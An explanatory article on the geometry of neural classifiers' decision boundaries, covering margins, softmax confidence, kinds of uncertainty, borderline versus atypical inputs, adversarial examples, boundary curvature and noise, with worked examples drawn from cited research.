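# How neural classifiers behave near the edges of the categories they learn

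## What are a category boundary, a borderline input and an atypical input?

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. It may label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a film review "positive" or "negative". The network learns its sorting rule from training examples, most of which people have labelled. The classifier's decision boundary is the set of points, among all possible inputs, where its answer switches from one category to another.

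Researchers usually grade classifiers by accuracy, the share of test inputs they get right, but accuracy is a poor measure of how a classifier behaves near a category boundary. A classifier can be right 95% of the time and still flip from near-certain "cat" to near-certain "dog" on a change that nobody can see, or have low confidence on pictures that people find obvious. This matters to anyone who wants to use a classifier's uncertainty. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) describes a self-driving car in which a supervising program switches off the autopilot when the scene ahead is too uncertain. If that program relies on the classifier's own confidence, it helps only if the confidence drops on those scenes.

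### From an input to an answer

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. The network passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to the results (a common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero). The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each category. We write f_i(x) for the logit of category i on input x. The classifier's answer is the category with the highest logit.

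A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a further step turns the logits into probabilities. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_i(x) = e^(f_i(x)) / Σ_k e^(f_k(x))

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three logits would not change them. The highest probability, here 0.67, is the classifier's confidence.

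Softmax outputs are called probabilities, but they don't necessarily measure how likely each category is to be correct, because softmax produces positive numbers that add up to one for any input. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives two examples of confident errors on test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A well-regarded network wrongly labelled one photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

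### The decision boundary and the margin

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define the boundary between categories i and j as the set of inputs on which the two logits tie:

f_i(x) = f_j(x)

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. Strictly, this definition is too broad, because it includes points where, for example, cat and dog tie but fox scores higher, and the classifier's answer doesn't change there. The relevant points are those where i and j tie for the highest score. Confidence at such a point is exactly 0.5 when there are only two categories, and can be lower when there are more, because the other categories take some of the probability.

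The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that produces a tie. For a single rival category j, Elsayed and colleagues write that distance as the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f_i(x + δ) = f_j(x + δ), where δ is the change to the input x. *The Missing Margin* (2023) describes how to search for the margin in practice, by finding the nearest tie with each rival category separately and keeping the shortest distance. Nobody can compute this distance exactly for deep networks, so published margins are approximations.

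The size of a change to an input depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. A small colour image might consist of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If every number changes by 0.01, the image moves 0.01 by the maximum norm, which records only the largest single change, and about 0.55 by the Euclidean norm. Changing one number by 0.55 and leaving the rest alone would give the same Euclidean distance but look very different. As *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out, any reasonable distance can be used to define a margin, but a figure quoted without its norm means little.

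The gap between the two top logits looks like a margin, and some authors call it one. It is easy to compute and it is not a distance. Elsayed and colleagues connect the two with an approximation that treats the logits as straight-line functions near x:

distance ≈ |f_i(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives, which points in the direction in which a logit increases fastest. When distance is measured with the Euclidean norm, the denominator is also a Euclidean norm; other norms require the dual norm in the denominator. Multiplying every logit by five multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by five, so the distance stays the same while the confidence rises. An input can therefore have a large logit gap and still lie very close to the boundary.

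A third choice is to measure distance inside the network. Each layer outputs a list of numbers that describes the image in terms of features. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compares margins in these hidden spaces with margins in pixel space and gaps between logits. Distances in a hidden space can differ from those in pixel space because the layers in between stretch some directions and compress others. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes thousands of pixel values but may hardly move it in hidden space. Adding a faint pattern that suits the network's weights changes the pixel values very little but can move the image far in hidden space.

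Feature space also has no natural unit of length. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's output by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten makes every distance measured at that layer ten times larger without changing any of the network's answers. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) notes this effect of rescaling, and *The Missing Margin* adds that layers of different sizes make models hard to compare. And the nearest tie in feature space may be a point that no actual image produces.

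### The best that any classifier could do

Comparing a network's answers with the best possible ones requires a standard that doesn't depend on the network. Let P(y|x) be the true class probability, which is the share of all inputs identical to x that belong to category y. The Bayes classifier always picks the category with the highest P(y|x), and no classifier that sees only x can make fewer errors on average.

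A small example shows what such a classifier does. Suppose that two kinds of object, A and B, are equally common, and that each object comes with a single measurement x. For A the measurements follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on −1, for B one centred on +1, and both have a variance of 1. At any given x, the odds of A against B are the ratio of the heights of the two curves:

e^(−(x+1)²/2) / e^(−(x−1)²/2) = e^(−2x)

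so that

P(B|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

This gives 0.50 at x = 0, 0.73 at x = 0.5, 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.98 at x = 2. The Bayes classifier labels an input B whenever x is above zero. It is wrong about 16% of the time because that much of each bell curve lies on the wrong side of zero.

A network whose logits were x for B and −x for A would reproduce these probabilities exactly. Now compare a network with logits 5x and −5x. Its boundary is in the same place and it gives the same answer to every input, so its accuracy is identical. Yet at x = 0.5 its confidence is 0.99, where the right figure is 0.73. Another network might have logits x − 0.3 and 0.3 − x, which is the correct slope around the wrong point. At x = 0.2 it answers A, although 60% of such objects are B. Whether confidence changes at the right rate and whether the boundary sits in the right place are separate matters, and a good result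 on one says nothing about the other. (Agreement between confidence and the observed frequency of being right goes by the name of calibration.)

### Doubt in the input and doubt from lack of data

At x = 0 the Bayes classifier has no basis for choosing between the classes, and more training examples would not provide one. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

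In the example of A and B, epistemic doubt is doubt about where the boundary belongs. Suppose a learner puts the boundary halfway between the average A and the average B in its training set. With five examples of each kind, the boundary will typically be about 0.3 away from its correct position at zero. With five hundred of each, the typical error falls to about 0.03, but the two bell curves overlap as much as before.

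Aleatoric uncertainty, usually described as irreducible, is irreducible only while the measurements stay the same. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can remove some of it. If each object has a second, independent reading with the same two distributions, the best possible error rate falls from 16% to about 8%, and an object at x = 0 whose second reading is +1 is now B with probability 0.88. Similarly, when a photograph of an animal is blurred, the uncertainty comes from the photograph, and a sharper one might remove it.

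A single softmax output does not distinguish borderline inputs from atypical ones. A confidence of 0.5 may mean that similar inputs are evenly divided between two categories, or that the training data contained nothing like this input and the logits happen to be close together. Methods for distinguishing these cases exist, but *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work that questions whether they can be cleanly separated in large models, where missing knowledge and randomness often interact.

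### How people treat the edges of categories

So far, each object has been either an A or a B, even if we couldn't tell which. With many everyday categories, some objects are neither clearly in nor clearly out. For example, someone can know everything about a pair of bookends and still wonder whether they are furniture.

Psychologists studied such cases in the 1970s and found two kinds of gradation. The first is typicality. Eleanor Rosch had 209 students rate, on a seven-point scale, how well items fitted their idea of a category, using ten categories such as fruit, bird and furniture, with 50 to 60 items in each. *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975) reports that the average ratings from two random halves of the group correlated at 0.97 or higher. Averaging over a hundred people hides much individual variation, so this figure overstates how closely any two students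 agreed, though nearly all of them agreed on the best examples. The scale also did not separate very poor examples of a category from non-members, because its bottom score covered both.

Category membership is also graded. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave thirty students 540 pairs of an item and a category, and asked in two sessions whether each item belonged to its category. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their minds between sessions, up to 22% of the time according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*.

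Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the 1978 items and found a correlation of 0.89 between an item's typicality and the share of students who judged it to be in the category. For 324 of the items, that share was between 5% and 95%, so at least two of the thirty students disagreed with the others. The experimenters chose the items, so this two-thirds figure doesn't estimate how many everyday things people would disagree about. Whales and tomatoes were exceptions to the correlation. Fewer students judged whales to be fish than their typicality would predict, and more judged tomatoes to be fruit.

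Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, accounts for most of this with a threshold model. Typicality rises steadily with an item's similarity to the category's central example, while the share of people who accept the item as a member stays near zero at low similarity, climbs through a middle region and levels off near one. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are on the upper plateau because both are clearly birds. Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization*, observes that this difference in typicality shows up in English, where one can say that a penguin is technically a bird but would hardly say so of a robin.

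The S-shaped curve of acceptance resembles the curve for P(B|x), but the two coincide only if P(y|x) is defined as the share of informed people who would apply the word y to x. This definition is natural for a category like bookends, where there may be no hidden fact about whether an object belongs. Much of the work that compares classifiers with people uses it, usually without saying so.

### Three kinds of input that are easy to confuse

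A *borderline input* is one whose category informed people dispute or find unclear, such as the bookends or a scrawled digit halfway between 4 and 9. Weiss and colleagues define an input as truly ambiguous if more than one category has a probability above zero. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because in the example of A and B it covers every input, including x = 3, where the chance of A is about one in four hundred. People would call an input borderline only if more than one category had a substantial probability. A classifier handles such an input well if it spreads its probability across the categories roughly as informed people spread their votes, and it hardly matters which category it ranks first.

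An *atypical input* is an unusual member of a category that people still classify without doubt, such as a penguin among birds. Because people agree on the category, the classifier should get it right, though it can reasonably be less confident if the training set held few penguins, since that is epistemic uncertainty. Weiss and colleagues describe a medical system that reads ultrasound images for signs of cancer. If a patient has an implant, and few training images showed one, the system may mistake it for something relevant, while a human expert would not be confused. If instead the image holds too little information to decide, the input is borderline, and a probability that reflects this uncertainty lets the patient choose whether to have further tests.

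An *adversarial example* is a clear input that someone has moved across the boundary by altering it slightly, in a chosen direction, so that the classifier's answer changes but people's answer does not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a classifier correctly labelled negative. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" made the classifier label it positive. The classifier should keep its original answer in such cases. The definition needs the condition about people because a new answer would be correct if the alteration had turned the digit 3 into a passable 8.

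The three are easy to confuse because all of them can lie near a classifier's boundary and produce low confidence. But each network has its own boundary, whereas ambiguity, as Weiss and colleagues stress, is a property of the task. They ran an ordinary classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and inspected the 300 on which its softmax probabilities were most spread out. They judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. Some of the rest were not valid digits, and others were clear digits that the network was unsure about. They acknowledge that the selection was subjective, but ambiguous images would still be a small minority of the 300 even if they misjudged several.

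Weiss and colleagues also tested 16 methods for flagging inputs that a classifier is likely to get wrong. The methods that did best on ambiguous images did worse on adversarial images and on images unlike the training data, and vice versa.

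## How far from the boundary do ordinary inputs lie, and what shape is it?

Even a clear photograph of a horse usually lies close to a category boundary when distance is measured in pixel values. Paiton and colleagues tested 100 small colour photographs on an ordinarily trained network and found that 98 lay within 0.25 of a boundary, in a space that measures about 55 from corner to corner. Yet random noise several times larger than 0.25 rarely changes a network's answer. Both findings can be true for reasons that have more to do with high-dimensional geometry than with neural networks.

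### How to estimate a margin

The simplest estimate of the distance to the boundary is the approximation given earlier, |f_i(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖. If the gap between two logits is 8 and shrinks by 6 for each unit of movement, the logits should tie 8/6, or about 1.33, units away. The estimate is exact only when the gap shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose the input is a single number x, the gap is x² − 1, and we start at x = 3. The tie is at x = 1, a distance of 2, but the formula gives 1.33 because the gap shrinks more slowly as x approaches 1. Applying the formula again from the new position adds 0.53, and a third application adds 0.13, for a total of 1.99.

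DeepFool, a search method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, estimates an image's margin, which is its distance from the nearest boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* describes the steps. The program replaces each category's score with its straight-line approximation at the current image, finds the nearest point where a rival category's approximate score ties with the original category's, and moves the image there. It repeats this until the network's answer changes. The length of the total displacement is the estimated margin.

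Any such search gives only an upper bound on the margin, as do all the distances below. If an altered image gets a new answer, a boundary lies somewhere on the straight line between it and the original, so the margin can't be longer than the alteration. It may be shorter, because the search follows the local slope and can miss a closer boundary in another direction. Ruling that out requires a proof that the answer stays the same at every point within a given radius. This problem is NP-hard in general, and no known efficient method solves every case.

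The same paper used DeepFool to track the margins of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images while a network learned Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The average margin jumped after the first pass through the data and then declined, even while the test error was still improving. Training and test images were about equally close to the boundary, and misclassified images were much closer than correctly classified ones. The decline suggests that, after the first pass, training moves the boundary closer to the data. But DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the margin, so the decline could also mean that its search became more effective as the network changed. The paper recommends checking the result with other methods.

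### Fifty directions from each image

A single shortest alteration gives little information about the boundary's shape, so Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary in many directions. They used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, each 32 pixels square and stored as 3,072 numbers, and took ten test images per category that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they used an optimiser to search for the shortest alteration that changed the answer, then the shortest one at right angles to the first, then one at right angles to both, and so on up to fifty, always keeping the pixels within their valid range.

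They did this for two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. Each came in an ordinary version and an adversarially trained version, which had learned from images altered to cause errors. Their results for ResNet-50 appear as accuracies scaled by each network's score on the full test set. Dividing out that score gives the share of the 100 images whose answer had changed at each distance:

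| Length of alteration (Euclidean) | Ordinary training, nearest direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

An alteration of length 0.25, spread evenly over the image, changes each number by 0.0045, about one step on the 256-level brightness scale that image files normally use.

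The tenth direction is the more surprising one because, if the boundary were a single flat plane, every direction at right angles to the shortest route would run parallel to the plane and never reach it. The first direction may not be exactly the shortest, so the others could still reach a flat plane. But ten directions at right angles to one another could all reach it within 0.25 only if the plane lay within 0.08 of the image. For at least 43 of the 100 images, the optimiser found the tenth crossing within 0.25 but no crossing within 0.1. Unless it missed much closer crossings, the boundary around these images bends or consists of several pieces belonging to different rival categories.

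A boundary that is close along fifty axes could still be far away in directions between them. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the space spanned by the axes and used binary search to find the boundary along each. As they added axes, the distance grew smoothly but more slowly than the number of axes. In most cases the boundary was not much farther away between the axes than along them, though for some images it was considerably farther. This is evidence against an early suggestion that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets, and against a later one that they come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

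The size of this region is uncertain for two reasons. Fifty dimensions are under 2% of the 3,072 available. The distances between axes also include only directions where the boundary was crossed at valid pixel values, which for the ordinary network could be as few as 40% of those sampled. In the rest, the boundary lay beyond the valid range, so the reported distances probably make the boundary look closer than it is.

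The pattern is also weaker on MNIST's handwritten digits. An alteration of length 2 in the nearest direction changed the ordinary network's answer for about 98% of the digits, but one of the same length in the tenth direction changed it for only about 5%. For more than 95% of the digits, the optimiser found fewer than thirty directions. Paiton and colleagues attribute this to the pixels, most of which are already close to black or white and leave little room for changes.

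The two ordinary networks had nearly the same distances to the boundary despite their different architectures, while adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther away. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method matters much more than architecture or test accuracy. The table supports the claim about accuracy, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50 has the larger margins but the lower test accuracy (90.8% against 95.3%). The evidence on architecture is weaker because both networks belong to the same family and the CIFAR-10 comparison used only one trained copy of each version, although five copies of each MNIST network gave similar results.

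### Curvature

A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so tighter bends have higher curvature, and a straight line has zero curvature. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. For example, a cylinder curves around its axis but is straight along it. In a 3,072-dimensional space, the boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface with 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, each with its own direction.

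Paiton and colleagues computed the boundary's principal curvatures, which are the eigenvalues of the shape operator, a matrix that records how the perpendicular to the surface turns as one moves along it. The calculation needs the second derivatives of f_i − f_j. These are of no use in a ReLU network, whose boundary is made of flat facets, so the team trained versions of the networks with a smoother function in place of ReLU. In their convention, positive curvature means that the boundary bends towards the image and negative curvature means that it bends away. At the boundary point closest to the image, the radius of any inward curvature can't be smaller than the distance to the image, because some other part of the boundary would then be closer.

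They measured the curvature of the boundary around 50 of the images. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved inwards in some directions and outwards in others. The ordinary network's boundary had negative average curvature around its closest crossings, and was more curved there than at points between two test images. It was also more curved within the space of the ten nearest directions than within randomly chosen spaces. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially close to the images.

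Much of this agrees with older work by Fawzi and colleagues. According to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, they found that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and curved in only a few, with a bias towards negative curvature. However, Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong. They tested two of them on spheres, whose curvature is known. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, where every curvature should be 1, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by about 150 on average, while one by Poole and colleagues was off by 0.1.

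The second failure looks less serious. On all nine test spheres, the error of Poole's formula equals the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions. One extra zero in a list of otherwise correct values would produce exactly this error, which would hardly matter in 3,072 dimensions.

Adversarial training also changed which categories lay near an image. For each category, Paiton and colleagues computed the entropy of the rival labels found around its images, which is higher when the labels are more varied and more evenly mixed. In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised this entropy for eight of the ten categories (for deer, from 1.41 to 1.98) and lowered it for birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues take this to mean that closeness in an adversarially trained network tells us less about which categories are similar in meaning. In the WideResNet, however, entropy rose for only six categories.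 For cats, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the WideResNet. With ten images per category, the effect could easily be smaller than it looks.

### Why noise rarely crosses a nearby boundary

Suppose an image lies at distance d from a flat boundary, and let w be the vector of length 1 that points straight at it. Add noise z, made up of n independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noisy image crosses the boundary only if the part of the noise that points along w is larger than d. That part, w·z, is a weighted sum of independent normal variables whose squared weights add up to 1, so it too is normal with standard deviation σ, however large n is. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the error rate μ under noise is

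μ = P(w·z > d) = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, illustrate this with noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is 0.23 away. The squared length of the noise is a sum of n squares that average σ² each, so its typical length is σ√n, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × 55.4, or about 5.5. The noise therefore moves the image 24 times the distance to the boundary, but the image keeps its label 99% of the time because nearly all of the movement is parallel to the boundary. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically be only 0.17 long.

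Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and looked for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly takes small steps in directions that increase the network's error. Most results lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with distances larger than predicted.

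For individual images, the distance the formula predicts can differ noticeably from the distance the search finds. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, the model classified 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 as "frog", and the search found an error at a distance of 0.159. Ford and colleagues print a prediction of 0.081, though their formula gives 0.115 for the error rate they state. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with "miniature poodle", and the search reached it at 0.189. A search that could end in any category found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

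The flat-boundary formula still gives roughly the right distance when the boundary surrounds an image in many directions, because the tail of the normal distribution falls so steeply. Suppose that ten planes, at right angles to one another and equally far from the image, together produce the 1% error rate. Each then accounts for about 0.1%, and since Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09, each lies at a distance of 0.31, only a third farther than the 0.23 for a single plane.

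In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell pairs of categories apart, then searched for the smallest alteration to each image that changed the network's answer. They tested each image that had such an alteration with 2,000 random ones, each up to a fixed multiple of its length. About 90% of CIFAR-10 test images had such an alteration. At least one of the 2,000 random alterations changed the answer for only 2.6% of these images when the limit was five times the length, and for 41% when it was ten times. For two standard ImageNet networks, whose inputs have about 150,000 dimensions, the figures were 2.5% and 1.4% even at ten times the length.

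They also prove that if the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε, a random point within distance δ of the image falls on the far side with a probability of at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image and δ = 10ε, this probability is about one in ten million, so 2,000 attempts should succeed for roughly one image in 5,000. They succeeded for 41% of images. Some of the boundary must therefore be closer to the image than a flat plane at the distance found by the search. The boundary might bend towards the image, or the search may have overestimated the distance, since it gives only an upper bound. A flat boundary at 0.6 times the distance found would give about one success in 2,000 attempts, so a modest overestimate could be mistaken for curvature.

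Adding noise is a poor way to find the nearest boundary, but the error rate under sufficiently strong noise limits how far away errors can be. Ford and colleagues show that, for noisy images, this limit holds whatever the boundary's shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of noisy copies is misclassified, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the noise's standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A flat boundary gives the largest possible distance, and the five networks they measured came close to that distance.

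However, the theorem directly covers only the noisy copies, not the clean image. For example, an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small alterations, apparently because it had learned to round each pixel to black or white, but its accuracy under noise of σ = 0.3 was 78%, against 97% for an ordinary network.

### Is the closeness unavoidable?

An older experiment, reported by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, suggested that even a tiny error rate could force errors to lie close to most inputs. Instead of photographs, it used points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network had to tell which sphere a point came from, so the correct answer was never in doubt. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a search restricted to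 the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any equator. A cap covering 1% of the surface must therefore reach nearly to the equator, which puts it close to most other points. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that, of all sets covering a given share of a sphere, a cap lies farthest on average from a random point. Gilmer and colleagues used this result to derive a limit for any classifier. If its error rate on the inner sphere is μ, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, which is 0.10 for a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions. Networks of three different designs came close to this limit.

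They also trained a simpler network whose boundary was always an ellipsoid, so they could check each of its 500 axes separately. With unlimited data it learned a perfect boundary. With a million examples it still made no errors on 20 million random points, but well over half of its axes had the wrong length. An input mixes all 500 axes, so the mistakes in their lengths nearly always cancelled out, and only a search that targeted the faulty axes could reveal them.

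The argument is weaker for photographs, which don't fill their space as evenly as points fill a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an actual network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. Geometry and the error rate alone therefore do not account for how close the boundary is on MNIST. Adversarial training also supports this conclusion, because it increases the distance without reducing the error rate on clean images.

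### How much boundary there is

Distance to the nearest point is a worst-case measure. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate how much boundary a region contains, on the assumption that a smooth boundary takes up less room than a crumpled one. They scatter random points over the region and count the share that lie within a small distance ε of the boundary. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 gives the volume of a thin layer around a surface, and for small ε it reduces to

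share of points within ε ≈ 2εA/V

where A is the area of the boundary inside the region and V is the region's volume. The accuracy of the count depends on the number of points, not on the number of dimensions, so 100,000 points were enough.

To test whether a point is close enough to the boundary, the method shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the network's error. A point counts as close only if this single step changes the network's answer. The step can miss a nearby boundary, so the method gives an upper bound on distance and a lower bound on volume. It also measures distance by the maximum norm, whereas Weyl's formula requires the Euclidean norm. In high dimensions, the ratio between the two distances is almost constant for randomly oriented flat boundaries, so comparisons between networks should still hold.

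Burfitt and colleagues applied this to networks trained with different rates of dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step. In convolutional networks, which process an image in small overlapping patches, the volume of boundary around the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The volume around points halfway between categories tended to rise with dropout. In fully connected networks, the pattern varied with the dataset, and on MNIST it also varied with the training algorithm.

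A smaller boundary does not reliably mean a better classifier. For the convolutional networks, the number of training passes also rose with the dropout rate, so the changes are hard to attribute to dropout alone. The points "around the training images" are noisy copies of those images. For MNIST, each pixel's value changes by up to 0.2 in either direction, which displaces the image by about 3.2 in total. The measure therefore describes the boundary that noisy images meet, which can be quite different from the boundary closest to a clean image.

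### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

All of these methods treat two alterations of the same length as equally large, but people don't see them that way. In the images that Paiton and colleagues show for the adversarially trained network, one could mistake a ship with an alteration of length 1.12 for a car at first glance, while a horse with an alteration of length 1.2 is still plainly a horse. Alterations became noticeable from about the twentieth direction for that network, and only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one. Length alone is therefore not enough to judge a margin of 1, which may be too small if the altered horse still looks like a horse, or about right if the altered ship has begun to look like a car.

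A classifier can also easily have a large margin in pixels without learning to recognise anything. Burfitt and colleagues report that no two CIFAR-10 training images from different categories are closer than 0.22 by the maximum norm. A program that copied the label of the nearest training image, using that norm, would therefore keep its boundary at least 0.11 away from every training image. It would still be poor at recognising new photographs, because a cat on a lawn can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a frog on a leaf than to another cat.

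## Does confidence fall gradually as an input approaches the boundary?

Confidence never jumps. Every layer of an ordinary network is a continuous function, and so is softmax, so a small enough change to the input always produces a small change in confidence. "Small enough" can be very small, however. With two categories, confidence depends only on the gap g between the two logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

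Confidence rises from 0.5 at the boundary to 0.9 when the gap between the two classes' logits reaches 2.2, and to 0.99 when it reaches 4.6. The faster the gap grows as an input moves away from the boundary, the closer to the boundary confidence reaches these levels.

In the example of objects A and B, the correct network has logits x and −x. The gap between them is 2x, so confidence reaches 0.9 at x = 1.1 and 0.99 at x = 2.3. Multiplying both logits by 5 changes no answers but shrinks these distances to 0.22 and 0.46. This steeper network's average confidence over all objects is about 97%, while its accuracy is still 84%.

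An image classifier's confidence can fall much more steeply than this when distance is measured in pixel values. Paiton and colleagues tested an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 photographs, and an alteration of length 0.1 changed its answer for nearly half of them. If the network's confidence in one of those photographs was 0.99, its top logit exceeded every other logit by at least 4.6, and that gap shrank to zero within a distance of 0.1.

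### Distance in feature space

Confidence can change much more gradually in the feature space of the last hidden layer. The network computes each logit from these features with a single weighted sum, so the boundary between any two categories is flat there. The approximate formula for distance given earlier becomes exact:

f_i − f_j = ‖w_i − w_j‖ × distance to the tie between i and j

Here w_i is the list of weights that turns the features into the logit for category i.

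Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, uses this relation to bound confidence. Let δ be the distance to the nearest boundary and n the number of categories. Let ρ be the smallest value of ‖w_i − w_j‖ over all pairs of categories, and ρ′ the largest. Every rival trails the top category by at least δρ, so its exponential is at most e^(−δρ) times the top one, and there are n − 1 rivals. At least one rival trails by no more than δρ′. Therefore

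e^(δρ) / (e^(δρ) + n − 1) ≤ confidence ≤ e^(δρ′) / (e^(δρ′) + 1)

His example is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories using 768 features, with ρ = 0.876 and ρ′ = 0.969. The formulas give these limits:

| Distance to the nearest boundary, in feature space | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
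|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 14% | 60% |
| 1 | 21% | 72% |
| 3 | 61% | 95% |
| 5.07 | 90% | 99% |

For comparison, the average distance to the boundary was 5, and the smallest convex region containing all the training images was 10.4 across. Confidence therefore rises from its lowest values to a guaranteed 90% over about half the width of that region. A tiny change to an image's pixels can still change confidence suddenly, because it can move the image far in feature space.

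The transformer is the only worked example, since the draft's results section is still a placeholder. Yousefzadeh also states a tighter lower bound that uses only the weights for the nearest boundary. As he notes, that version can fail because a rival class with a farther boundary may still have the second-highest logit. The bounds in the table don't have this problem.

They also apply to every point in feature space, including points unlike anything in the training data. The full space is about 110 across, roughly ten times the width of the training region. An unfamiliar input gets low confidence only if its features lie near a boundary.

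### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises each training example by −log of the probability that the network gives to its label. With two categories, the penalty is log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the correct logit minus the other one. The penalty is 0.0067 when g is 5 and 0.000045 when g is 10, and it never reaches zero for any finite g. Training data are separable if some setting of the weights gets every example right. With such a setting, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 reduces every penalty, however large the logits already are.

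Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how this growth proceeds in a linear classifier, which computes its logits directly from the input with one layer of weights. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the total penalty. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + r(t)

where ŵ is the direction of the flat boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and r(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The boundary settles towards a fixed position, but the logits keep growing. They roughly double between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

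If the categories never overlap, very high confidence is correct. It is a problem when the categories overlap but the training data are separable. In the example of A and B, a training set with five objects of each kind has about an 18% chance of having every object on its proper side of zero. With a thousand of each, the chance is almost zero. But when each object has more measurements than there are objects in the training set, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the training data, even if the labels are partly random.

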